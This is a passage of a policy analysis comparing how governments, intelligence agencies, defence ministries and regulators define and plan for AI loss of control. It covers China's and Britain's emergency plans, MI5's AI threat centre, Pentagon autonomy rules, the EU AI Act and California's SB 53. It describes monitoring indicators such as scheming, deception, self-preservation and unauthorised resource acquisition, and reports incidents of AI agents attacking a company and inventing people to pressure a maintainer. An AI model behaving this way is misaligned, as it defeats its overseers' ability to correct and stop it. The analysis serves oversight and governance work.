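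On paper, China has three things that Britain lacks: AI in the emergency plan, an official principle about loss of control, and a severity scale for AI incidents. It is less clear whether they work together. The guidelines cover events such as AI-generated cyber attacks and tampering with models, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese rules mainly target harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes. Their account does not show that an official who declared an "artificial intelligence security" emergency would be thinking of loss of control.

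The two countries' scales would also make it hard to compare notes. Zhang and colleagues expect an AI catastrophe to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, and say that this is consistent with the most severe tier in China's natural disaster plan. On the British scale, dozens of casualties would generally count as "limited" harm, the second of the five levels, and damage in the billions of pounds as "significant", the fourth. An event at the lower end of their definition could therefore be catastrophic in one document and unremarkable in the other. (The comparison comes from setting the two scales side by side; no official has made it.)

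In the United States, the Strategic National Risk Assessment of 2011 set separate thresholds for cyber attacks on infrastructure and on data, but it was too early to cover modern AI. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, Congress required the Department of Homeland Security to assess threats to civilisation as a whole, and the department turned to RAND. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) covers AI together with nuclear war, severe pandemics, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes and rapid climate change.

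This list selects risks by the scale of the possible harm and does not separate sudden risks from slow ones, as British planners do. It includes asteroid strikes, which are sudden, alongside AI and climate change, which might do their damage over decades. The advantage is that AI gets its own chapter without anyone having to decide whether it is an event or a trend. But a list of dangers to civilisation is less relevant to the daily work of emergency services than a register with scenarios for floods and power cuts.

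### Planning for consequences whatever the cause

British planners could answer that a missing entry doesn't leave the country unprepared. The Cabinet Office describes the register as a planning tool that isn't meant to predict the future. The 2025 edition says that the underlying assessment covers a representative range of risks, rather than every risk, as a "cause-agnostic" basis for planning. Very different disasters can have the same consequences, such as mass casualties, contaminated land, and loss of electricity or water. The government can prepare for those consequences with stockpiles, expert teams and backup systems, and use them whatever the cause.

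The argument for planning for consequences is strong, and it applies to AI better than one might expect. The scenarios that Stix and colleagues costed include power cuts, pandemics, war and a cyber incident, and the British register already has entries for all of these. A hospital whose generators work in a storm will also have light if an AI agent brings down the grid. Officials also avoid an argument about definitions, because they can send out water tankers without first deciding whether control has been lost.

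The approach has failed before. Until 2023, the register's pandemic scenario assumed an illness like influenza, on the theory that a plan for flu would largely work for any disease that spreads through the air. When COVID-19 arrived, this supposedly general plan turned out to rely on assumptions specific to flu. The government has since rewritten its method to use several scenarios for a risk where appropriate, and its pandemic planning now covers all five routes of transmission.

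Generic plans may also be less ready than they look. In its study of space weather, the National Audit Office found that the centre of government did not fully know how different sectors would respond, or whether they intended to use generic or specific plans, and that the government had done little to test the plans in exercises. Space weather has its own entry, so officials have even less reason to assume that generic plans would cope with a risk that has none.

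The planners also do not apply their own principle strictly. The 2026 register has an entry for the failure of water infrastructure and a new one for a cyber attack on water infrastructure. Either could leave a city without drinking water, and the same tankers would be needed to supply it. But engineers can simply repair a burst main, whereas after a cyber attack they must first get the intruder out of the control system and keep them out. Under the rule in the 2025 edition, a risk gets additional scenarios if they would have substantially different impacts or require "significantly different planning".

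By that rule, there is a good case for giving loss of control its own scenario. Unlike a storm, an AI system working against its operators might react to the emergency response. It might copy itself elsewhere when they tried to shut it down, or interfere with the networks responders use to communicate. Restoring the power would not end the emergency. Responders would need people who understood the model, most of whom work for the company that built it. They would also need to know in advance which machines to disconnect and who could order it.

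The planners' best remaining objection is that no such system exists yet, and Bengio and colleagues reached the same judgement in February. That is a fair reason to give a scenario a low likelihood, but a weaker reason to have no scenario, because officials have already put several risks in the register's band for events with a chance below 0.2%.

Zhang and colleagues raise a different objection, that most of the effort should go into prevention rather than emergency response. They compare prevention to fire-resistant building codes and emergency response to fire escapes, and prefer the building codes. In their scheme, developers would say in advance which dangerous abilities they test for, what result would count as a warning, and what they would do if a model reached it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, have proposed a similar scheme, in which crossing a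 "yellow line" calls for extra precautions and crossing a "red line" can halt development or release.

The preference for prevention makes most sense for the most serious cases, because a government cannot plan its recovery from something irreversible. For anything less severe, it needs both prevention and a recovery plan. The warning lines would also help planners recognise when an emergency has started, which is harder with AI than with floods. A river has a gauge and a known height at which it overflows. AISI's tests are the closest thing Britain has to a gauge for AI, but the planners have not said publicly what test result would make them act.

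## Intelligence and cyber security agencies: a threat to be attributed and warned of

Intelligence analysts deciding whether a warning sign is serious enough to act on usually start by asking who might do the harm. For them, a threat is an actor with both the capability and the intent to cause harm. In 1958, the political scientist J. David Singer turned this into a formula in which the threat a government perceives equals estimated capability multiplied by estimated intent. If either estimate is zero, the perceived threat is zero too. France has nuclear missiles that could destroy London, but British officials don't consider France a threat because it has no intention of using them that way.

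Under this definition, AI mostly makes existing threats bigger by adding to the capability of states, criminal gangs or terrorists who already intend harm. A system that causes harm nobody intended is hard to fit into the definition.

### The American assessment of March 2026

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, released its latest Annual Threat Assessment on 18 March 2026. It covers AI alongside quantum computing under technological challenges, according to Wang's *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (2026). The Defense Post's *AI Tops National Security Threat List in 2026 US Intel Report* reports that the agencies called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and warned that adversaries were using it to increase their military power, cyber capabilities and global influence. They named China as the most prominent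 competitor, according to Kozlowskyj's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (2026). Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that they discussed AI in combat and economic competition but left out disinformation.

The agencies did mention human control. The journalist Ken Klippenstein quotes two sentences about it in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* (2026). In one, the agencies call it essential that "humans maintain control of the machines and how AI is used". In the other, they say that some applications need careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before anyone deploys them widely. Neither sentence refers only to weapons, but neither describes a system that has escaped its operators. The agencies seem to regard human control as a condition for using AI well, and not as a threat to track in its own right. (This is an inference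 from the quoted sentences.)

Klippenstein argues that the agencies say nothing about the dangers of AI beyond these sentences and one about its general impact on national security, and that the public debate must be overblown because the document doesn't mention a machine uprising. The first claim goes too far, given the warnings about adversaries. The second doesn't follow, because a list of hostile actors would omit a danger that involves none, even if analysts thought it serious. The assessment also predates July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

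The Department of Homeland Security had taken a similar approach in its own threat assessment in autumn 2024. Klippenstein lists the five AI problems it identified:

- disinformation and election interference
- cyber operations and financial crime
- extremist radicalisation
- the spread of chemical and biological knowledge
- tampering with AI systems' safety controls and training data

There is a person behind every one of them.

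### MI5 and MI6

The clearest exception is MI5. Hull & Humber Chamber's *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (2025) reprints the annual speech that its director general, Ken McCallum, gave on 16 October 2025. Much of the speech concerned terrorism and hostile states, whose growth he said was forcing the biggest shifts in MI5's mission since 9/11. On AI, he began in the usual way, describing how terrorists were using it for propaganda and to scout targets, and how states were using it to manipulate elections and sharpen cyberattacks (Insurance Journal, 2025). He then turned to "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control", as quoted by the House of Lords Library. McCallum said he was not "forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios", but that it would be "reckless" to ignore the potential for harm, according to The Independent.

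McCallum's wording is much broader than the 2026 international definition because it doesn't require great harm or a costly recovery. An agent that evaded its monitors for an hour could qualify. The wording is narrower in another respect, because "evade" suggests that the system acts to get away, which leaves out passive loss of control.

A year later, in a speech on 13 October 2026, McCallum fitted AI into the usual definition of a threat by calling it an actor. He said humanity has "no experience of facing an actor which is smarter than we are". He also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, with experts from AISI, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Constantin's *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (2026). It is MI5's third centre of this kind, after those for terrorism and state threats. Its job is to "separate the bluster from the realities"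 and give the government "a single version of the truth" so that departments don't offer competing views, which suggests that officials think they might.

The new centre may still spend most of its time on misuse. Of the possible misuses, McCallum worries most about people using AI to make biological weapons, which has not happened yet. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats*, the extremism expert Farah Pandith welcomed the centre as a response to AI "in the hands of bad actors" and did not discuss systems that act on their own.

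Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence agency, warned of "potentially catastrophic risks" from AI on 5 December 2026. According to Inquisitr's *MI6 chief Blaise Metreweli warns of 'potentially catastrophic risks' from AI* (2026), MI6 is tracking the risk that rogue actors will use AI to develop chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, or to attack national infrastructure and the cryptography that protects the global economy. The word "catastrophic" can mislead here because these rogue actors are people, not AI systems. However, Gulf News' *Could AI escape human control?* also lists human control among the things she said AI could threaten.

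Metreweli added that "released models cannot be recalled", as Constantin reported in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (2026). Such a release is irreversible, but it is not necessarily loss of control in the sense that AISI tests for, because every downloaded copy may do exactly what its user asks.

### Cyber agencies on AI agents

Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) takes the most traditional approach. Its *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), written for public bodies, lists AI agents among the assets at risk, along with data, networks and suppliers. Agents often hold powerful credentials and connect to databases and other tools, so a compromised agent can take unauthorised actions, move through the network and steal data. The assessment warns that poor integration makes agents more likely to be "misused or compromised", which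 treats the risk as a problem of insecure software. It advises public bodies to understand attackers' "motives and capabilities", the same pair as in Singer's formula.

The agencies list states and their proxies, criminals, hacktivists and insiders as threat actors. They note that an insider threat can come from the unauthorised use of AI tools as well as from malice. If a well-meaning employee can be an insider threat, an AI agent with the same passwords arguably could be too, but the agencies list only human actors.

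Security measures for a hijacked agent would often help with a misaligned one. In either case, limiting the agent's permissions limits the damage it can do, and logging its actions makes it easier to catch. The definition matters more after an incident. If an attacker hijacked the agent, investigators can find the intruder, close the hole and change the passwords. If the agent acted on its own, there is no intruder to find, and the cause will still be there when they switch the agent back on. They may not even learn that the incident happened. NCSC-IE found that few Irish public organisations had monitoring specific to AI, although most planned to expand their use of AI within a year.

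The American guidance that the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber defence agency CISA issued with NIST in October 2026 does not class a hijacking as primarily a control incident. The American definition therefore mostly excludes the problem at the centre of the Irish assessment.

In a joint announcement with the Cabinet Office that same month, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre itself used the term "AI loss of control risk" to mean autonomous systems evading human oversight, which is close to McCallum's phrase from the year before. The centre is working with AISI on how to respond to incidents involving agents, because a major incident could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are used to. The government is also considering how organisations should report near misses.

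### Applying warning methods to loss of control

During the Cold War, Western analysts listed steps the Soviet Union would probably take before an attack, such as calling up reservists, and watched for them. Intelligence agencies call this method indications and warning. In *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology propose using it for AI. Kelly is a former FBI agent who also served on the National Security Council staff. The team drew on interviews, four closed meetings with AI companies and researchers, and two crisis simulations that showed how little policymakers knew about loss of control.

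Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven indicators, which are behaviours that would in theory signal loss of control. They distinguish these from indications, which are documented evidence that such a behaviour has occurred. The right-hand column of the table is an inference about what someone outside the developer might notice.

| Indicator | Behaviour | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|
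| Scheming | Covertly pursuing a misaligned goal while appearing aligned | Very little |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users or situations, or manipulating operators | Complaints from the people targeted |
| Deception | Systematically giving people false beliefs | False claims, if anyone checks them |
| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Copies running on other servers |
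| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Gaining access, permissions or human help beyond its limits | Break-ins, stolen credentials, odd network traffic |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation | Failures that look like ordinary bugs |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing alignment while in use | Changes over time, if anyone keeps records |

An indication becomes a warning when it raises the assessment on a scale from 0 to 5. Suppose an agent disables the script meant to shut it down. If this happens only in experiments, the assessment is Level 1. An isolated case at a company using the agent would raise it to Level 2, and a consistent pattern across several companies to Level 3. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, measurable harm, signs of deliberate concealment, and three or more indicators together in one case. At Level 5, corrective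 measures no longer work and few ways remain to contain the damage. Organisations are meant to agree in advance how to respond at each level, so that they don't have to argue about it during a crisis.

Britain's terrorism threat level also has five steps, but it expresses how likely an attack is, while the proposed AI levels describe what people have already seen. With the AI levels, analysts don't have to give a probability they could hardly defend, but ministers learn less about what will happen next.

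AISI's hacking incident of July 2026 shows how hard the scale could be to apply. The incident began in a controlled evaluation, which suggests Level 1, but the agents acted against real people. One agent invented several people to pressure a software maintainer, arguably showing deception and manipulation, two of the three indicators that Level 4 mentions. Yet AISI found no resulting harm. Analysts could reasonably disagree about the level, even though this case was unusually well documented.

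Most incidents will be harder to see. A company can detect a break-in to its own network, but it can't see what the agent was told to do or how it reasoned. Details that emerged after the attack on Hugging Face showed that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and working together beforehand (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #79*, 2026). According to Constantin, OpenAI told MPs in October that more incidents with rogue AI might come to light. To use the seven indicators, an intelligence agency would therefore need developers to share their logs and test results. Otherwise, it would have to rely mainly on traces of unauthorised resource acquisition.

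The method also lacks the history that made it useful against armies. Analysts knew what mobilisation looked like because they had seen countries go to war, but nobody has seen a catastrophic loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues concede that there is no hard evidence yet of AI's potential for it, though they say that all seven indicators have appeared in experiments, academic research and real use. If so, analysts learn very little from counting indicators, and have to judge how often the behaviours occur, how serious they are and whether correction still works.

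Another difficulty is that the indicators describe what AI systems do, while the team expects loss of control to emerge gradually, as models gain influence over society, the economy and decision-making. People can give up control to a system that never schemes or resists shutdown, and none of the seven indicators would clearly detect that.

### The case for starting with an actor

The agencies have good reasons to keep looking for a person or a state behind an AI incident. If they identify one, the police can arrest a terrorist, or a government can sanction a state or expel its spies. Knowing who is responsible also helps analysts predict the next target. None of this works on a model, which can't be arrested or sanctioned.

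Most of the evidence also concerns people using AI to do harm. McCallum says MI5 has already caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. In 2025, he described AI systems that evade control as a potential future risk. MI5's caseload of state threats has quadrupled in a decade, according to Constantin, so spending time on a hypothetical adversary leaves less for existing ones.

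The agencies could add that wrongly suspecting an actor is often safer than wrongly assuming a malfunction. The victim of a break-in by an AI agent usually can't tell at first whether anyone sent it. If investigators mistake an attack for a malfunction, a foreign intelligence service may stay in the network for months. A state could also send an AI agent and then call the break-in an accident.

This last argument is weaker when the suspect is a nuclear power, because blaming China for something a runaway AI system did could start a crisis. Metreweli's call for crisis hotlines with China, which Constantin reported, makes sense whether or not China was responsible, since officials could use a hotline to complain about an attack or to ask whether there had been one.

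### Intent without a sponsor

Analysts can estimate the capability of an AI system that nobody sent much as they would a human attacker's, or use AISI's test results, but intent is harder to score. If they enter zero because the model has no political aims, Singer's formula gives a threat of zero, however capable the model is. If they enter the developer's intent, the threat is still close to zero, because OpenAI presumably didn't want its agents to attack Hugging Face.

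The agencies could replace intent with propensity, as AISI measures it. This is probably the best substitute available, but a terrorist group's aims tend to last for years and intercepted messages often reveal them, whereas a model's propensity can change with the wording of a prompt or the release of a new version. Most models in AISI's follow-up study often did what they had called harmful, so an intercepted message in which a model calls an action harmful would be poor evidence that it will avoid that action.

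It is also unclear who the actor would be. One model can run as thousands of copies with different instructions, and several copies can cooperate, as OpenAI's did. Attributing an attack to a model narrows the search, but investigators still need to know which copies carried it out, who was running them and what they had been told to do.

The NSA and CISA avoid the question of intent by asking whether anyone instructed the agent to act as it did. This test is more practical because investigators can apply it without a theory of model intent. They do need records of the agent's instructions, which usually belong to the company that was running it. The test also doesn't settle who should lead the response when there was no human attacker.

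## Defence ministries: command over military systems

In the armed forces, the commander who orders the use of a weapon is responsible for what it does, and defence ministries apply the same idea to AI. For them, control means that people in a chain of command exercise judgement over the use of force, and that a system does what its commander intends. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, defines the chain of command as the "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control.

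For defence ministries, a weapon can act alone and still be under control, as long as an authorised person decided to release it and it does what that person intended. A homing torpedo steers itself towards a ship, but no navy regards it as out of control.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The latest public version seems to be *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Trump's memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and a review every year after that.

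The Pentagon classifies weapons by who selects the target. The examples below come from Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

| Category | Who selects the target | What the operator does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | Chooses a target or a specific group of targets | Anduril's Altius drone, as operators reportedly use it |
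| Operator-supervised | The weapon | Watches and can stop an attack | The Altius, as Anduril markets it |
| Autonomous | The weapon | Nothing further after activation | Russia's V2U, according to Ukrainian intelligence |

The Altius appears twice because the category depends partly on what a military allows a weapon to do. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but operators have made the final decision to attack.

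The boundaries can also become unclear during a mission. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes before launch. The formation counts as a specific group, but it has scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the swarm then finds and attacks the tanks individually, it is uncertain whether a person selected those targets.

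Weapons in all three categories must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but a person doesn't have to approve every shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy*, written before the 2023 revision, points out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop".

The Pentagon's directive generally requires senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon twice, before development and before fielding. Its developers must show in realistic tests that it works as expected against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander set, or else stop or get further instructions from an operator. Operators need training, controls they can understand and a clear way to switch functions off. Some supervised defensive weapons, such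 as those that shoot down incoming missiles, don't need the senior review, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the review for others when there is an urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit these waivers, and noted that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

The Pentagon defines failure broadly, as a system not working as intended, whether because of a software fault, human error, jamming or hacking. The result it most wants to avoid is an "unintended engagement", in which a weapon hits people or objects that its operators did not mean to target. A drone that destroyed an ambulance by mistake and then landed on command would have failed by this standard. It would not count as loss of control under the 2026 international definition, because the operators regained control at once. (This comparison is an inference from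 the two texts.)

It is harder to say how much human judgement is "appropriate". According to Just Security, the term has no formal or agreed definition, and American diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make it more specific in June 2026, in its draft of the annual defence act for 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require:

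- supervision by human operators, with enough monitoring data to do it
- a way to intervene or stop the system
- fail-safes that allow manual control
- records of how the system selected its targets

The draft would also ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A new repository would collect reports of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that weapons work as expected, although the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

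A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned the defence secretary that a rapid update could compress testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The Pentagon is moving quickly. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described plans for a new command that the defence secretary had proposed only two months earlier.

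### British policy

The British government has no official definition of an autonomous weapon. *Proceed with Caution* (2023), a House of Lords committee report, recommended adopting one, but the government declined. The Ministry of Defence's policy, set out in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), instead calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That could mean an operator supervising the weapon as it works, or a commander setting limits on it beforehand.

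The ministry turned this policy into instructions for staff in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024). The instructions cover AI throughout defence, whereas the American directive covers only weapons. Each major part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for AI. Teams must assess a system's ethical risks before using it, and riskier projects need more senior approval. Teams must also make clear who is responsible for the system, how people will control it at each stage of its life, and whether those people understand it well enough.

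By this standard, a system fails if it performs outside the limits its developers tested and accepted. Control can also fail before anything goes wrong, if nobody responsible for the system understands what it is doing. This second kind of failure is an inference from the ministry's principles. It usefully adds to the American idea of an unintended engagement because it applies to software that never fires a weapon, such as a planning tool that could give commanders plausible but bad advice for months.

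### Captured weapons and stolen information

American defence officials were already using the phrase "loss of control" for other things. Stix and colleagues found that it could refer to captured nuclear or autonomous weapons, lost information, mishaps and near misses in air combat, or interference with command and control. The original 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 warned of failures that could lead to loss of control of weapons "to unauthorized parties".

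In most of these cases, control passes to an enemy or a thief. An officer who heard that a company had lost control of an AI system might therefore start looking for an intruder when there was none. No public source documents this mistake, but it would be easy to make in the first hour of an incident.

### General-purpose AI in the armed forces

Defence bodies have begun to address control of general-purpose AI, mostly for systems they want to use. Trump's memorandum applies to all AI that national security agencies adopt, and requires it to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action, and steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. Together, the two properties come close to the civilian idea of being able to direct,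 correct and stop an AI system.

However, the memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The requirement followed a dispute with Anthropic in February and March. Anthropic had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

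The dispute shows how much depends on whose control a definition protects. Under the European Commission's definition, a developer that can shut down its model remotely has kept control of it. To a general who needs the model in the middle of a battle, the same off switch is a way to lose control. Both concerns are legitimate, but they conflict if a model begins to misbehave on a military network. The developer would probably understand the problem best, and the military may have deliberately removed its ability to intervene. (This conflict is inferred from the texts; the memorandum does not discuss it.)

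The memorandum's definition of incident response has a similar gap. It covers degraded performance and lost or leaked data, including from malfunctions and attacks, but an agent that skilfully pursued the wrong goal might not show any degradation. *Pathway to AI Readiness*, guidance from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office for organisations adopting AI, treats risk even more narrowly. Its risk management checklist has six questions on matters such as cybersecurity audits, security incidents and who authorises deployment, but none on whether operators could stop a system that resisted them.

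In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, led by the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must develop policy on adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that existed when the law passed, including systems that approach or reach AGI, and on reducing their risks. It must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The order is a clear sign that American defence planning now includes AI much more capable than today's, but the policy covers only the department's own use of such systems.

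The directive may also need to cover more than weapons. Just Security finds it unclear how AI agents that analyse incoming data and propose plans to commanders fit into the Pentagon's categories. AI already automates or advises on steps before and after a weapon fires, including in the war in Iran. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* therefore argues for treating the software that links these steps as a weapon system in its own right. Otherwise, software could choose which targets an officer sees, even if the officer makes every final decision to attack, as the rules require.

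### The Geneva talks

Countries have spent more than ten years discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members. On 21 November 2026, they gave a group of government experts two years to draft an international instrument, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). They put off deciding whether it will be legally binding. Members decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those that opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

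Negotiators at the talks use much the same idea of control as the defence ministries. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft by the expert group, refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A later draft made this somewhat more concrete, and Human Rights Watch (2026) asked negotiators to keep that draft's assurances that only a human could change a weapon's targets and mission, and that people could deactivate or neutralise it.

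Human Rights Watch also wanted the word "human" to apply to both "judgment" and "control". The final report of the group chaired by Robert in den Bosch, adopted in September, appears to refer to "control and human judgement". He used those words in presenting it, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A government could read that wording as allowing software to do some of the controlling, provided a person exercises judgement somewhere.

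Governments already interpret human control over weapons differently. Turkey said it should not require constant direct control throughout a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia agreed that human control was important but wanted each state to decide how to exercise it. Austria said humans must always remain in control, and complained that a few delegations had made last-minute changes to the text and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The International Committee of the Red Cross still wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

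Delegates had less trouble with the question of responsibility. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), the draft recognised that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines. The head of MI5 called AI an "actor" that same autumn, but the Geneva talks still treat a weapon as a tool, however autonomously it operates.

### What command can and cannot reach

A chain of command lets a defence ministry enforce its definition. The armed forces can name the officer responsible for a system, write down what it is supposed to do, test it against that and refuse to field it if it fails. If a problem appears later, a commander can order every unit to stop using it, and an officer who ignores the order faces military discipline. AISI can't order a company to do any of this. Defence ministries also don't need to settle whether a model has aims of its own, because their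 definition requires only that the weapon did something its commander did not intend.

The definition specifies which weapons need approval and who must give it, but not how much judgement is enough. A commander who approves the swarm's attack on the tanks may be formally responsible for everything that follows without being able to foresee much of it, though investigators would still know whose decision to examine.

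Directive 3000.09 exempts cyber weapons, even though the best-documented cases of AI agents attacking outsiders, in July 2026, involved hacking. Other defence policies would cover a military hacking agent, but it would not go through the directive's special review for autonomous weapons.

The main limit is that command applies only to the military's own systems. If a civilian model brought down a power grid, no commander would have authorised its use, and there would be no military intention to compare with its behaviour. The armed forces might help restore order, but in Britain they would normally do so at the request of a civilian department. Conversely, the EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

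Soldiers and civilians may well use versions of the same model with the same flaw, because Trump's memorandum calls for making the most advanced commercial models broadly available to national security staff. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than an outside regulator, accountable for how the armed forces use AI. If the flaw appeared on a military network, a commander could order the unit to stop using the model, and the Pentagon could cancel the developer's contract, but neither step would stop civilians from using their copies.

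## Regulators and legislators: a duty placed on developers

Civilian regulators have no chain of command over the companies that build AI models, so legislators give developers legal duties and penalise those that break them. A company has to be able to tell whether a duty applies to it, preferably before it spends heavily on training a model. The legal texts therefore define loss of control only briefly and mostly specify how large a model must be for the duties to apply, which risks its developer must look for, and which events the developer must report to the authorities.

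### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) explains that the Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic), although the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The amount of computation is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can estimate it before training begins.

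Developers of these models must test them by trying to make them misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the European AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them. The voluntary Code of Practice, rather than the Act, defines loss of control, in terms of the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. It is one of four risks that every signatory to the Code must assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. The Code lists possible sources of the risk, such as deception, self-replication and resistance to having a goal changed. A signatory that finds the risk unacceptable must not go ahead with the model.

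Signing the Code helps a developer show that it complies with the Act, but does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Only harmonised technical standards can create that presumption, and Schwab and colleagues found that none yet exists for general-purpose models. Developers that don't sign the Code are therefore bound only by the Act's shorter list of duties, not by the Code's detailed rules.

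Developers' duty to report incidents is much narrower than their duty to assess risk. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. It requires model developers to report these "without undue delay". The Code sets signatories deadlines of two days for critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A model copying its own weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) out of the company counts as a cybersecurity breach. A developer must therefore look for every kind of loss of control in advance, but has to report one that occurs only if it also fits one of these categories.

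The Code defines near misses but leaves the developer to judge whether one has materially undermined its case that the model is safe. If the developer decides it has, the AI Office will hear of it soonest through an update to the company's safety documents.

The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes. A company that sells the same model to banks and armies presumably still has to meet the Act's civilian requirements for that model.

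### California

California's Senate Bill 53 became law on 29 September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The central term is "catastrophic risk". In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. The model must also do one of three things:

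- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The plan must cover risks from models that only the company's own staff use, including the risk that such a model gets around oversight. Developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months. Covering internal models is sensible because a model could escape control long before the public has heard of it.

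Separate rules cover the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report. There are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

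The law does not define "loss of control", so whether an incident must be reported under this item depends mostly on whether it caused death or injury. One broken arm would be enough, since the 50-person threshold applies to catastrophic risk and not to this item. If no one is hurt, the developer has nothing to report under this item, even if it has completely lost control of the model. Only the fourth item requires developers to report a dangerous model before it does any harm.

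Developers must report incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", such as the police. The developer must therefore decide what kind of emergency it has before it knows whom to call. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the office will publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027.

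California's emergency planners will therefore hear directly from developers, while British planners have no comparable legal channel. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out the law could affect AI governance well beyond the state.

Like the Europeans, the Californian drafters made an exception for the state. "Catastrophic risk" does not include risks from lawful activity of the federal government. The exception does not appear in the item on loss of control, though, so a developer might still have to report a model that injured someone while a federal agency was using it. (This is an inference from how the clauses fit together.)

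### New York

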